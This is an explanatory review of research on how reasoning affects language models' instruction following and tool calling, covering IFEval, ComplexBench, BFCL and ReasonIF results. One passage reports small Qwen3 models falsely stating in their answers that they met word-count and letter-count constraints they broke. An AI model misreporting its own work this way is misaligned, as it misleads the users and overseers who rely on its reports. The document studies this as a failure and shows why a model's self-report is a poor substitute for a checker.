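# Tool-calling and instruction-following degradation in reasoning language models

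## What are reasoning models, tool calls and instruction following, and how are they measured?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Reasoning models do far better than older chat models on mathematics and programming, and many software agents now run on them. Agents also need to follow instructions and call tools. Instruction following means meeting the explicit requirements in a request, such as "no commas" or "answer in German". Tool calling means producing structured output that names a function and its arguments, for outside software to execute. Tool-calling and instruction-following degradation is a loss in either ability when a model reasons before responding, or after it has been trained to reason. Some studies from 2025 and 2026 found such a loss, while others found no loss or found a gain. The studies made different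 comparisons and used different scoring methods, so interpreting their results requires some knowledge of how the models and tests work.

### How a reasoning model gets to an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model first generates its thinking, usually between a pair of special markers, and then the final answer or tool call. The thinking stays in the model's context, so a plan or calculation written there can improve or worsen the answer or tool call. Users often see only the answer because the surrounding software removes the thinking.

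Developers reach such a model by two main routes. One is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail. The company took a base model, gave it problems in mathematics, code and logic, and sampled 16 outputs per problem. A program then scored each output. Half of the reward was for accuracy (the final answer matched, or the code passed its tests) and half for format (the thinking sat inside its markers). Training raised the probability of outputs that beat the average of their group. An output with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

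$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Without the format reward, a correct output gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

This reward does not depend on what the thinking contains, or on whether the answer follows instructions such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The thinking still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English with Chinese and was weak at writing and open questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added rounds of supervised training, as well as reward models for helpfulness and safety. The last reinforcement-learning stage used general instruction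 data only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

The other route is distillation, in which a smaller model learns through supervised training to reproduce a stronger model's solutions, including its long chains of thought. DeepSeek-AI made its smaller R1 models this way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models, where it gave better results than reinforcement learning and took less compute.

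The larger Qwen3 models went through supervised training on long chains of thought, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. A later stage mixed examples with and without thinking, so the same weights can run with thinking switched on or off. Researchers have relied heavily on this switch. Qwen3 also has a "thinking budget" that caps the length of the thinking.

### One tool call, step by step

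*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) describes a real test item that offers a model three weather functions: one takes a city and a date, one takes coordinates and returns a forecast, and one takes coordinates and a date. A user might want the temperature at latitude 52.5, longitude 13.4 (central Berlin) on a day last March.

The harness, meaning the software around the model, starts by putting a description of each function into the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the type of each argument. The user's request follows. The model generates its thinking, if thinking is on, and then something like this:

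`{"name": "weather.get_by_coordinates_date", "arguments": {"lat": 52.5, "lon": 13.4, "date": "2026-03-03"}}`

The call is still only text at this point, so a parser in the harness has to find it, separate it from any thinking or prose, and turn it into data a program can use. Model families write their calls in different formats and need different parsers, and a mismatch can cause a correct call to be lost before anything runs. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports this happening with Google's Gemma models. If parsing succeeds, the harness runs the function and appends the result to the conversation as a new message, labelled as tool output. The model then generates again with that result in its context, and may produce another call or a final answer that ends the loop. An agent on a long task repeats this loop many times.

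The Berlin request can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | What the model produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | A call to the forecast function | The function runs and returns the coming days |
| Wrong arguments | The right function with latitude and longitude swapped | The function runs and returns the temperature at a point in the sea off Yemen |
| Invented function | A call to `weather.get_history`, which is not on the list | The harness has nothing to run and returns an error |
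| Missed call | "It was about 7 °C", with no call at all | The user reads a made-up number |

An invented function is the easiest of these errors to catch, because any harness can check the function's name against a list. A wrong value, such as a swapped latitude, triggers no error. The opposite of a missed call is over-calling, where the model calls a tool although none of the available tools fits the request. Many papers use "tool hallucination" more broadly, to cover inventing a tool or its output, or using an irrelevant tool as if it fitted.

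### IFEval and ComplexBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following. It uses only constraints that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word, an answer entirely in lowercase or an output in valid JSON. The test has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types. The program checks only these constraints, so an essay that meets its required word count can pass even if it is dull or false.

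Constraint-level accuracy (IFEval calls it instruction-level) is the share of constraints that responses meet, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. For the prompt "Describe the weather in Berlin in at most 50 words, with no commas", a 38-word response with one comma meets one of the two constraints, so it fails at the prompt level. If responses to 100 such prompts break 20 constraints in total, constraint-level accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90%, wherever the errors fall. Prompt-level accuracy is 90% if the errors fall in pairs on ten prompts, and 80% if they fall on twenty different prompts. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% by constraint and 76.9% by prompt.

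Responses can also be scored strictly or loosely. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands. Loose scoring checks eight versions of it, with the bold and italic marks, the first line or the last line removed in every combination, and passes the constraint if any version passes. This keeps a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that was over the word limit until the checker removed a line. Two papers central to this subject use different measures. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports loose accuracy by constraint, while *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports strict accuracy at both levels, so the drops they report can't be compared directly.

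IFEval's constraints are listed side by side. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, which tests constraints that depend on one another. Its 1,150 instructions combine constraints all at once ("And"), as tasks in sequence ("Chain"), or as branches that apply under some condition ("Selection"), and they can nest these structures. One example asks the model to introduce a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the Mona Lisa, which contains no animal, so the model should answer in Chinese.

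Each instruction comes with yes-or-no scoring questions, 5,306 in all. Rules settle the ones about counts and keywords, after a language model has picked out the relevant part of the response, and a language model judges the open-ended ones directly. Then a dependency rule applies. If $r_q$ is the verdict on question $q$, and $Dep(q)$ is the set of questions it depends on, the final verdict is

$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in Dep(q)} r_p$$

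A question passes only if every question it depends on also passes. An English introduction to the Mona Lisa, however well written, fails the question about the branch and therefore every question about how the text in that branch should look. The benchmark score is the fraction of all questions that pass, so it resembles constraint-level accuracy, except that one early mistake can make several questions fail.

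Wen and colleagues checked the method against human annotators on 200 instructions and found agreement on 87.8% of questions. Random errors largely cancel out when the same judge scores a model with and without thinking. A judge's bias toward one style of answer would be a bigger problem, because thinking can change the style of a model's answers.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The usual benchmark for tool calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its simplest parts are single requests, in four categories described in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026). "Simple" items offer one function and need one call. "Multiple" items offer several functions but still need only one call. "Parallel" items need several independent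 calls, and "Parallel-Multiple" items need several calls and offer several functions to choose from.

To score these, BFCL parses the model's call into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the function name and arguments, and compares it with the accepted answers. Because this doesn't require running each function, Patil and colleagues could extend the test to thousands of them. In Qi's version of the check, an argument passes if its value matches any entry in a list of acceptable values. The Berlin call with swapped coordinates would fail this check, although a live harness would have run it without an error.

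PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page lists four versions of the benchmark. Version 2 added functions and requests from real users and companies, version 3 added conversations over several turns, and version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. According to the evaluation of EngGPT2, version 3 contains 1,150 expert-written single-turn items, 1,351 user-contributed ones, 800 multi-turn conversations, and 1,122 items where no offered tool fits and the right response contains no call. The last group measures over-calling, but a model that cannot call tools at all also does well on it.

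In the multi-turn part, the scorer tracks a simulated environment, such as a file system, and after each turn compares its state and the returned values with a reference. A model must pass every turn to pass the item. Half of these items withhold a function or a piece of information at some point, and the model should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the scorer skips the turn where the model should ask, so a model that guesses which stock the user wants to buy scores the same on that turn as one that asks. A model that asks again on the next turn, where the reference contains a call, fails the whole item.

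Liu and Han then matched 223 of these incomplete requests with complete versions, and scored whether each model acted when it had the information it needed and held back when it didn't. On that measure, gpt-5.4 ranked first of seven models, at 80.7%, but the official score on the same incomplete requests ranked it sixth. So if thinking led a model to ask more questions, its BFCL multi-turn score could fall while its judgement improved.

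There are two smaller reasons to be careful with BFCL scores. *STAR* (2026) notes that models may have seen the older, static items in their training data. Papers also calculate the "overall" score differently. *STAR* describes the version 3 total as a weighted average, the EngGPT2 evaluation uses an unweighted one, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) follows the official version 4 procedure, which is not a simple mean of the six categories it reports. Scores for single categories are safer to compare.

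### Three comparisons, and what each can show

Studies of degradation use these benchmarks in three designs.

The least resource-intensive design compares prompted reasoning with a direct answer. Li and colleagues ran models on IFEval and ComplexBench with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Qi also controlled the number of reasoning tokens. With a budget of zero, the model is prompted to output a JSON function call immediately. With a budget of 64, for example, it is prompted to think step by step, its reasoning is cut off at 64 tokens, and a fixed line then introduces the JSON. This design works on any model, with or without reasoning training, and varying the budget shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning.

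Prompting an ordinary chat model to reason has a weakness as a test, because it changes two things at once. It adds reasoning text to the model's context, and it changes the wording of the prompt, which now includes one more instruction to follow. Prompted reasoning may also be quite unlike the reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Qi's test models are all ordinary chat models, small ones from the Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families. A lower score under prompted reasoning is therefore evidence about prompting, and only indirectly about reasoning models.

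Comparing the same weights with thinking on and off removes most of that difficulty. Senthil Kumar ran five sizes of Qwen3 both ways on identical IFEval prompts, changing only the signal that switches the mode. The runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, so random sampling had little effect on the results. Senthil Kumar passed only the final answer to the checker. Otherwise, a single comma in the thinking would fail a "no commas" prompt.

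This design isolates the effect of thinking at run time in a given model. It also lets a researcher examine flips, the test items that pass in one mode and fail in the other. An unchanged average can hide many flips in both directions, which matters if a product depends on one particular constraint. But the design can't measure the effect of reasoning training, because both modes come from the same training. If that training had damaged instruction following equally in both modes, the comparison would not reveal the damage.

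To measure the effect of reasoning training, a study has to compare a model before and after it. Ideally, researchers take one checkpoint, apply only reasoning training, and test both versions on the same prompts. Often they have only finished models to compare. Li and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and acknowledge that such pairs are not fully controlled, since the reasoning model may have had other training too. R1 did have other training. Even in a controlled comparison, if the trained model also thinks during the test, the result combines the effect of the training with the effect of that thinking.

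The designs are most useful together. Let $A$ be a model's score before reasoning training, $B$ its score afterwards with thinking off, and $C$ its score afterwards with thinking on. Then

$$C - A = (B - A) + (C - B)$$

If $A$, $B$ and $C$ were 80, 74 and 77, training would have lowered the score by six points and thinking would have raised it by three. A study that measured only $A$ and $C$ would report a three-point drop, which a reader might well blame on thinking. In practice, $B$ can be measured only in models that let users turn thinking off, and it rarely isolates the effect of reasoning training. Qwen3's thinking-off mode is partly the product of a separate training stage, so $B - A$ includes the effects of everything the developer changed between the two versions.

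All of this assumes that the harness stays the same. Turning thinking on often adds a second parser, which has to strip out the thinking before the tool-call parser or the IFEval checker reads the rest. An error in this added parser looks the same in the final score as an error by the model.

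## Does thinking before answering make a model break explicit instructions?

Thinking makes models break some instructions they would otherwise follow, but it also corrects some failures. In the best-controlled test on IFEval, the net change was below four points, with losses in one model family and mostly gains in another. The larger losses that first drew attention to the subject came from prompting models to reason step by step.

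### Prompted reasoning on IFEval and ComplexBench

Li and colleagues prompted models to think step by step about the constraints, writing their thinking after "THINK:" and their response after "ANSWER:". In a preprint, they reported that accuracy fell in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in every model on ComplexBench. The NeurIPS version covers more than 20 models and again reports consistent drops.

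These are some of the preprint's scores, as percentages of constraints met on IFEval and of scoring questions passed on ComplexBench:

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, prompted to reason | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
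| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the model. Llama-3-8B lost 16 points on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 lost less than one and Mixtral gained three. The length of the reasoning explains very little of this variation. Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between thinking-token count and change in score ranged from −0.18 to +0.15.

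Llama-3-8B's result is also odd because the model loses 16 points on IFEval but less than one point on ComplexBench, which has harder instructions. If reasoning had weakened the model's general ability to keep track of constraints, its ComplexBench score should have dropped sharply too. One possible explanation is that IFEval fails a response for a single stray character, so a small model that misuses the "THINK:" and "ANSWER:" labels could lose many points for formatting alone.

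### Examples of help and harm

Li and colleagues also read through all 541 IFEval items and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, looking for cases where reasoning changed the result. They sorted these into four patterns, two in which reasoning helps and two in which it hurts:

- It helps with structure, such as valid JSON or quotation marks around the whole response.
- It helps with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times or leaving off the final full stop.
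- It hurts when the model plans the content and neglects a mechanical constraint, such as a word limit or an all-lowercase rule.
- It hurts when the model adds something well meant that breaks a constraint, such as an English translation in a response that should be entirely in another language.

One prompt requires a job application letter that ends with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a full stop after the number and failed. With thinking on, it wrote in its reasoning that the phone number had to be the last text in the letter, then left the full stop off.

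In one example where thinking hurt, the user asks for a magazine advertisement for a hotel-booking product, written without commas, and tells the model to repeat the request before starting. Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the request and passed. With thinking, it noted both constraints correctly but also repeated the sentence telling it to repeat the request. That sentence contains a comma, so the response failed.

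A third example raises a doubt about the scoring. The user asks for a haiku in Italian, again with no commas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's haiku, written after thinking, has no commas, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it meets every constraint. They still count it as a failure because there were commas in the thinking. This may be an exception, since they say elsewhere that they scored the answer. But if they checked the thinking as well as the answer in many other cases, almost every response to a "no commas", "lowercase only" or "Italian only" prompt would have failed, regardless of the answer. Several of the violations they list under harmful additions are of this kind, so the 13-of-14 result may overstate how often the answers themselves got worse.

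### Products sold with and without thinking

The preprint also compares two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, and the gaps are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its built-in thinking and 90.2% with it, a difference of about three of the benchmark's 834 constraints. On ComplexBench it scored 69.8% without thinking and 69.0% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% on IFEval and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, while their ComplexBench scores differed by 0.1 percentage points.

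Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a hybrid model whose thinking can be switched on or off, so comparing its two modes is close to a same-weights test. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were trained separately, and comparisons between separately trained models can be badly misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) measures a subjective quality of responses that it calls "warm restraint". An earlier reading of the data had suggested that reasoning damages this quality, but when the same weights ran with thinking on and off, none of 11 models got significantly worse and three got significantly better. Large losses appeared only between separately trained reasoning and chat models. Warm restraint is very different from following an explicit instruction such as a comma ban, but the comparison between V3 and R1 has the same confound.

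### The same weights with thinking on and off

Senthil Kumar's study avoids both problems, since the weights are the same with and without thinking and the checker sees only the final answer. It covers the five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, whose thinking can also be switched off. The table gives strict accuracy by prompt. "Fixed" is the share of prompts that fail without thinking and pass with it, and "broken" is the reverse.

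| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Change (points) | Fixed (%) | Broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
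| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

Every Qwen3 model lost accuracy, three of the four Hunyuan models gained, and the fourth did not change. The losses did not shrink steadily with model size, since the 32B model lost more than the 8B and 14B models.

These net changes are small enough that they could plausibly be due to chance. In the 1.7B model, which had the largest Qwen3 loss, thinking turned about 64 passes into failures and 45 failures into passes. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twelve. The other four sizes provide weaker evidence, such as the 14B model's 29 new failures and 26 new passes. None of the five losses would be convincing alone, but all five models did worse with thinking,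 and they did so again when Senthil Kumar repeated the runs with two other random seeds. A small real loss in Qwen3 therefore seems likely, though the models share their prompts and much of their training, so their results aren't independent.

The share of prompts whose result changed between thinking and non-thinking modes is much larger than the net change in accuracy. It was 10% to 20% for the Qwen3 models and 19% to 24% for the Hunyuan models. Hunyuan-7B has the same accuracy in both modes, but nearly a quarter of its results changed.

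### Which constraints improve and which get worse

If the flips were random, there would be little more to say about them. Senthil Kumar found that they depend partly on the type of constraint, and sorted IFEval's 25 types into three groups:

| Group | Constraint types | Change in Qwen3 with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Number of words, frequency of a letter, number of highlighted sections, number of placeholders, a set number of paragraphs with a given first word in one of them | +5.3 points |
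| Precision (9 types) | All capitals, all lowercase, no commas, quotation marks around the response, exact ending, repeating the request, two separated responses, a postscript, response language | −8.5 points |
| Neutral (11 types) | Among others: JSON format, forbidden words, keywords, titles, number of sentences, number of bullet points | +0.6 points |

Planning constraints apply to the whole response, so a model plausibly benefits from working out the structure in advance. Precision constraints mostly depend on exact form, and one wrong character can break them.

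Senthil Kumar grouped the constraint types after seeing the Qwen3 results, and put a type in the precision group because Qwen3 did consistently worse on it with thinking on. The precision group's 8.5-point loss therefore follows from this grouping and isn't evidence that thinking hurts performance on precision constraints in general.

Hunyuan is the real test, because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before looking at its results. In all four models, planning constraints improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points and precision constraints worsened by 5.3 to 9.6. This is fairly strong evidence that the pattern extends beyond Qwen3, particularly because Hunyuan's overall scores mostly moved in the opposite direction from Qwen3's. But two model families are a small sample, and the averages weight rare constraint types as heavily as common ones.

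The name "planning" is also broader than the data support. Counting sentences, bullet points or keywords requires keeping track of the whole response, just as counting words does, but Qwen3 showed no stable change on any of these three, so thinking doesn't improve counting in general.

The grouping also fits awkwardly with the case study by Li and colleagues. One of their two examples of thinking helping is the application letter with an exact ending, and the other requires the model to repeat the user's request. Senthil Kumar puts both constraint types in the precision group. However, the examples come from a different model, and thinking can help with individual prompts of a type that it harms on average. Examples chosen as clear illustrations are also weak evidence of how thinking will affect a constraint type in another model.

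Even where compliance with planning constraints improves on average, a model can plan for one and still miss it. In one of Senthil Kumar's examples, a user asked Qwen3-1.7B for two poems totaling at least 300 words. In its thinking, the model planned at least 150 words for each, but it wrote only 247 in total and added "(Word count: 300)" at the end. In another example, Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form using the letter i fewer than six times. While thinking, it went through candidate headings and phrases letter by letter, made several mistakes, and settled on a total of five. The finished form contains 69 because the model based its total on the headings and then filled the form with words like "proficiency" and "reliability". In both cases, the model falsely states at the end of its answer that it met the constraint, so a model's own report of compliance is a poor substitute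 for a checker.

### How much of the precision loss is answer length?

A longer answer has more chances to break an instruction. Suppose each word has a 0.1% chance of breaking a "no commas" rule. A 150-word answer then fails about 14% of the time, and a 217-word answer about 20%. If thinking made answers longer, it could reduce precision scores even if the chance of an error per word stayed the same.

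Thinking lengthened some of Qwen3's answers. The mean length rose at every model size, by 11 to 67 words, with the biggest increase in the 1.7B model. In the larger models the median fell slightly, so the typical answer stayed about the same length while a minority grew a lot.

To see how much this matters, Senthil Kumar kept only the cases in which the two answers had similar word counts and recalculated the changes:

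| Answers compared | Share of cases kept | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

The precision loss falls from 8.5 points to about 2, while the planning gain hardly changes. Length therefore appears to account for roughly three-quarters of the loss.

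That probably overstates the effect of length, because matching also removes failures that have other causes. Suppose a user asks for a response in lowercase and the model, after thinking, adds an explanatory paragraph with ordinary capitals. The answer is longer, but it breaks the constraint because the model decided to add an explanation. Matching on length drops this case and so attributes the failure to length. Senthil Kumar therefore calls the matched figures a robustness check, not a causal estimate. A builder could easily try limiting the length of the answer when thinking is on, but that is unlikely to recover the full 6 points.

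### Tests in which thinking helps

The small Qwen3 losses from thinking are specific to IFEval in English. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B parameters, with and without thinking, on checkable instructions in 14 Indian languages. Thinking raised accuracy by about 5 to 8 points at nearly every size, but barely changed it in the smallest model. It also narrowed the gap between English and the Indian languages. Thinking may help more in these languages because the extra text gives the models room to work out instructions in languages they handle less well.

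New prompts in English also produced mixed results. For its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote 57 prompts using IFEval's types of constraint and ran every model four times. Models were unlikely to have seen these prompts in training, though they may have seen IFEval's. The team also wrote 63 conversations in which a constraint from an early turn applies later, such as a request to remind the user of something whenever a certain topic comes up.

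| Model | Single prompts, less thinking | Single prompts, more thinking | Conversations, less thinking | Conversations, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (off, on) | 75.0 | 70.6 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (off, on) | 62.7 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (off, on) | 63.2 | 66.7 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (off, on) | 68.9 | 70.2 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort, high effort) | 70.2 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 93.7 |

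GPT-5's score on single prompts rose with each increase in effort, from 70.2% at minimal effort to 82.5%, 86.4% and then 88.6%. This is evidence against any general claim that thinking distracts a model from simple constraints. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 4.4 points, in line with the declines Li and colleagues found in earlier Claude models, but with 57 prompts, that is a difference of two or three prompts per run.

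Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 13 points on single prompts and lost almost 4 in conversations, and Qwen3 also improved on the first test and got worse on the second. The FlagEval team read some of the thinking from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and found that the models usually recalled the constraints from earlier in the conversation but didn't apply them in the response. The 300-word poem failed in much the same way. Many of the other reasoning models in the report also did slightly worse in conversations than their non-thinking versions. For example, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B scored 56.0%, while the version that answers directly scored 63.1%. Most of these losses are small, at no more than three conversations per run.

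Thinking helps more when an instruction goes against a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such instructions in English and Chinese. One requires ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, written without a list or separate paragraphs. Another requires the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. A language model judges the responses, and its verdicts matched human experts' 98% of the time.

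Zhang, Lei and colleagues ran Qwen3 models in both modes and found that thinking raised the scores consistently. They also tested separately released versions of Qwen3, one trained to think and one trained to answer directly. On the English instructions, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the direct version 40.3%. Training as well as thinking separates these two versions, but their scores by type of instruction are revealing:

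| Type of instruction (English) | Direct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the usual formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Give deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Include deliberate errors in the text | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Write code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Notice that a question is faulty | 34.8 | 5.9 |

The gains are largest where a direct answer would follow a strong habit, such as using bullet points for a list of advice, answering an easy question correctly, or ending the application letter with a full stop when the prompt forbade it. Where the direct version already did well, as with code comments, the thinking version did slightly worse.

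The last row shows a real failure, in which models don't point out that every choice is wrong, but no explicit instruction tells them to do so. One of these questions asks how many televisions two workshops can assemble in 20 days, at 36 and 40 a day, and offers the choices 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The correct total is 1,520. A model that picks the nearest option is arguably following the question's format too faithfully. Thinking doesn't make the error inevitable, since GPT-5 at high effort scored 60% on these questions.

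### A test with business instructions

Users of commercial systems seldom ask for a letter to appear a set number of times. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) used 600 queries from business settings. The model played a role such as IT support agent, answered from documents supplied with the query, and had to follow rules about format, tone, subject matter and procedures. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers and counted every violation.

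GPT-5 at medium effort had the fewest rule violations, with 660, or 1.1 per query. GPT-5-mini had 700, and Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had 731. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, with 1,330.

The violation counts reported by Tripathi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that thinking models consistently follow instructions better than others. GPT-4.1, which does not think before answering, had 782 violations, fewer than the reasoning models o4-mini (812) and DeepSeek-R1 (1,061). Claude Sonnet 4, with its thinking switched off, did better than every reasoning model outside the GPT-5 family, though it may have benefited from judging its own responses. GPT-5's lead can't be attributed to thinking alone, because its lead is over older and differently trained models.

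Only one comparison in the study isolates the effect of thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,202 violations with thinking off and 1,094 with a thinking budget of 5,000 tokens, a 9% reduction that still left almost two violations per query. The same model also improved with thinking in the FlagEval test.

### Results from newer models

Two studies from 2026 include models released after these tests, though neither used a standard instruction-following benchmark. In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks from fields such as finance and aerospace. With thinking, Grok 4.1's score on the tasks' component problems rose from 45.1% to 53.6% and GLM-4.7's rose from 40.8% to 47%, while Qwen3-Max's fell from 55.9% to 49.3%.

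These figures measure whether code is correct, so they bear on instruction following only indirectly, and the error analysis is more relevant. With thinking on, models made far fewer reasoning errors but more often mixed their thinking into the final code, which broke the required format. Such code won't run even if the algorithm is good. This differs from the failures on IFEval, which came from longer answers and additions meant to be helpful. A harness can sometimes catch thinking that ends up in the code.

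*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, which resemble IFEval's letter and punctuation constraints. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate without thinking, at 89.9%. Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on four tasks where it already scored near the maximum. According to the paper, thinking adds little to an easy operation but can still introduce variation in how the model writes its answer.

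That idea would explain much of the evidence. Thinking tends to help when a model has to work out how to satisfy an instruction, as with unfamiliar languages, unusual formats and some counting constraints. It is more likely to hurt when the model would have complied anyway and only needs to avoid a mistake. But this pattern is pieced together from separate tests, and GPT-5's 18-point gain on ordinary constraints doesn't fit it well. The model and its training clearly matter too.

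### Instructions about the thinking itself

All of these tests concern the answer. A user may also want to control the thinking, for example to keep it short and save money, or to have it in a language they can read and check. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models are much worse at following instructions about their thinking than instructions about their answers.

Kwon and colleagues' benchmark pairs each of 300 questions, mostly from mathematics and science, with one instruction about the model's thinking. The instruction sets the language of the thinking, limits its length, requires a disclaimer at the end, requires JSON or capital letters, or bans commas. They then ran the same questions with the same instructions applied to reasoning that the model writes in its answer. They used six open-weight models because the companies behind closed models such as Claude did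 not make the full thinking available.

On average, the models followed 15.6% of the instructions in their thinking and 57.3% in their answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had the best score for answers, 78.7%, but scored only 25.0% for its thinking. In one example, the user limits the reasoning to fewer than five words and asks for the sum of 10 and 5. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answers 15, but its thinking breaks the limit in the first sentence, which is about the user's wish for short reasoning.

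Compliance varied greatly by instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language, and every model did so at least 27% of the time. No model produced its thinking in JSON or in capitals. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-OSS-120B wrote valid JSON 75% of the time when the instruction applied to its answer. Even a score of 20% on the word limit may not show that a model followed the instruction, because Kwon and colleagues set the limit so that GPT-OSS-120B's thinking would meet it a fifth of the time without any instruction.

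All six models also complied less often on the question sets they found harder. This held after adjusting for the length of the thinking, but each correlation is based on only five question sets.

A model that ignores an instruction about its thinking can still give a fully compliant answer, and if the product hides the thinking, the user may lose nothing. The failure matters to anyone who relies on reading the thinking or pays for it by the token. Kwon and colleagues suspect that reasoning training causes it by rewarding results and giving little weight to the form of the thinking. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu, Li and colleagues, describes a related conflict between reasoning ability and instruction-following in mathematics.

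Kwon and colleagues tried two ways of improving compliance. In one, they told the model that its thinking had broken the instruction and let it try again. This raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Models could see their earlier work on the second attempt, so they tended to think less and met the word limit more often, which inflated the gain.

The other approach was further training. Kwon and colleagues rewrote thinking that GPT-OSS-20B had produced so that it followed the instructions, then trained the model on 238 such examples. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. Training on another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. They attributed the lost accuracy to overfitting, since the training examples differed from the test questions. If that is right, better-matched examples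 might avoid much of the loss, but they didn't test this.

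## Does reasoning training itself weaken instruction following?

Supervised training on long chains of thought usually weakens instruction following, and open models have often lost around 20 points on IFEval after it. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers seems to do much less harm, and there was none in the most closely matched comparison.

### MathIF

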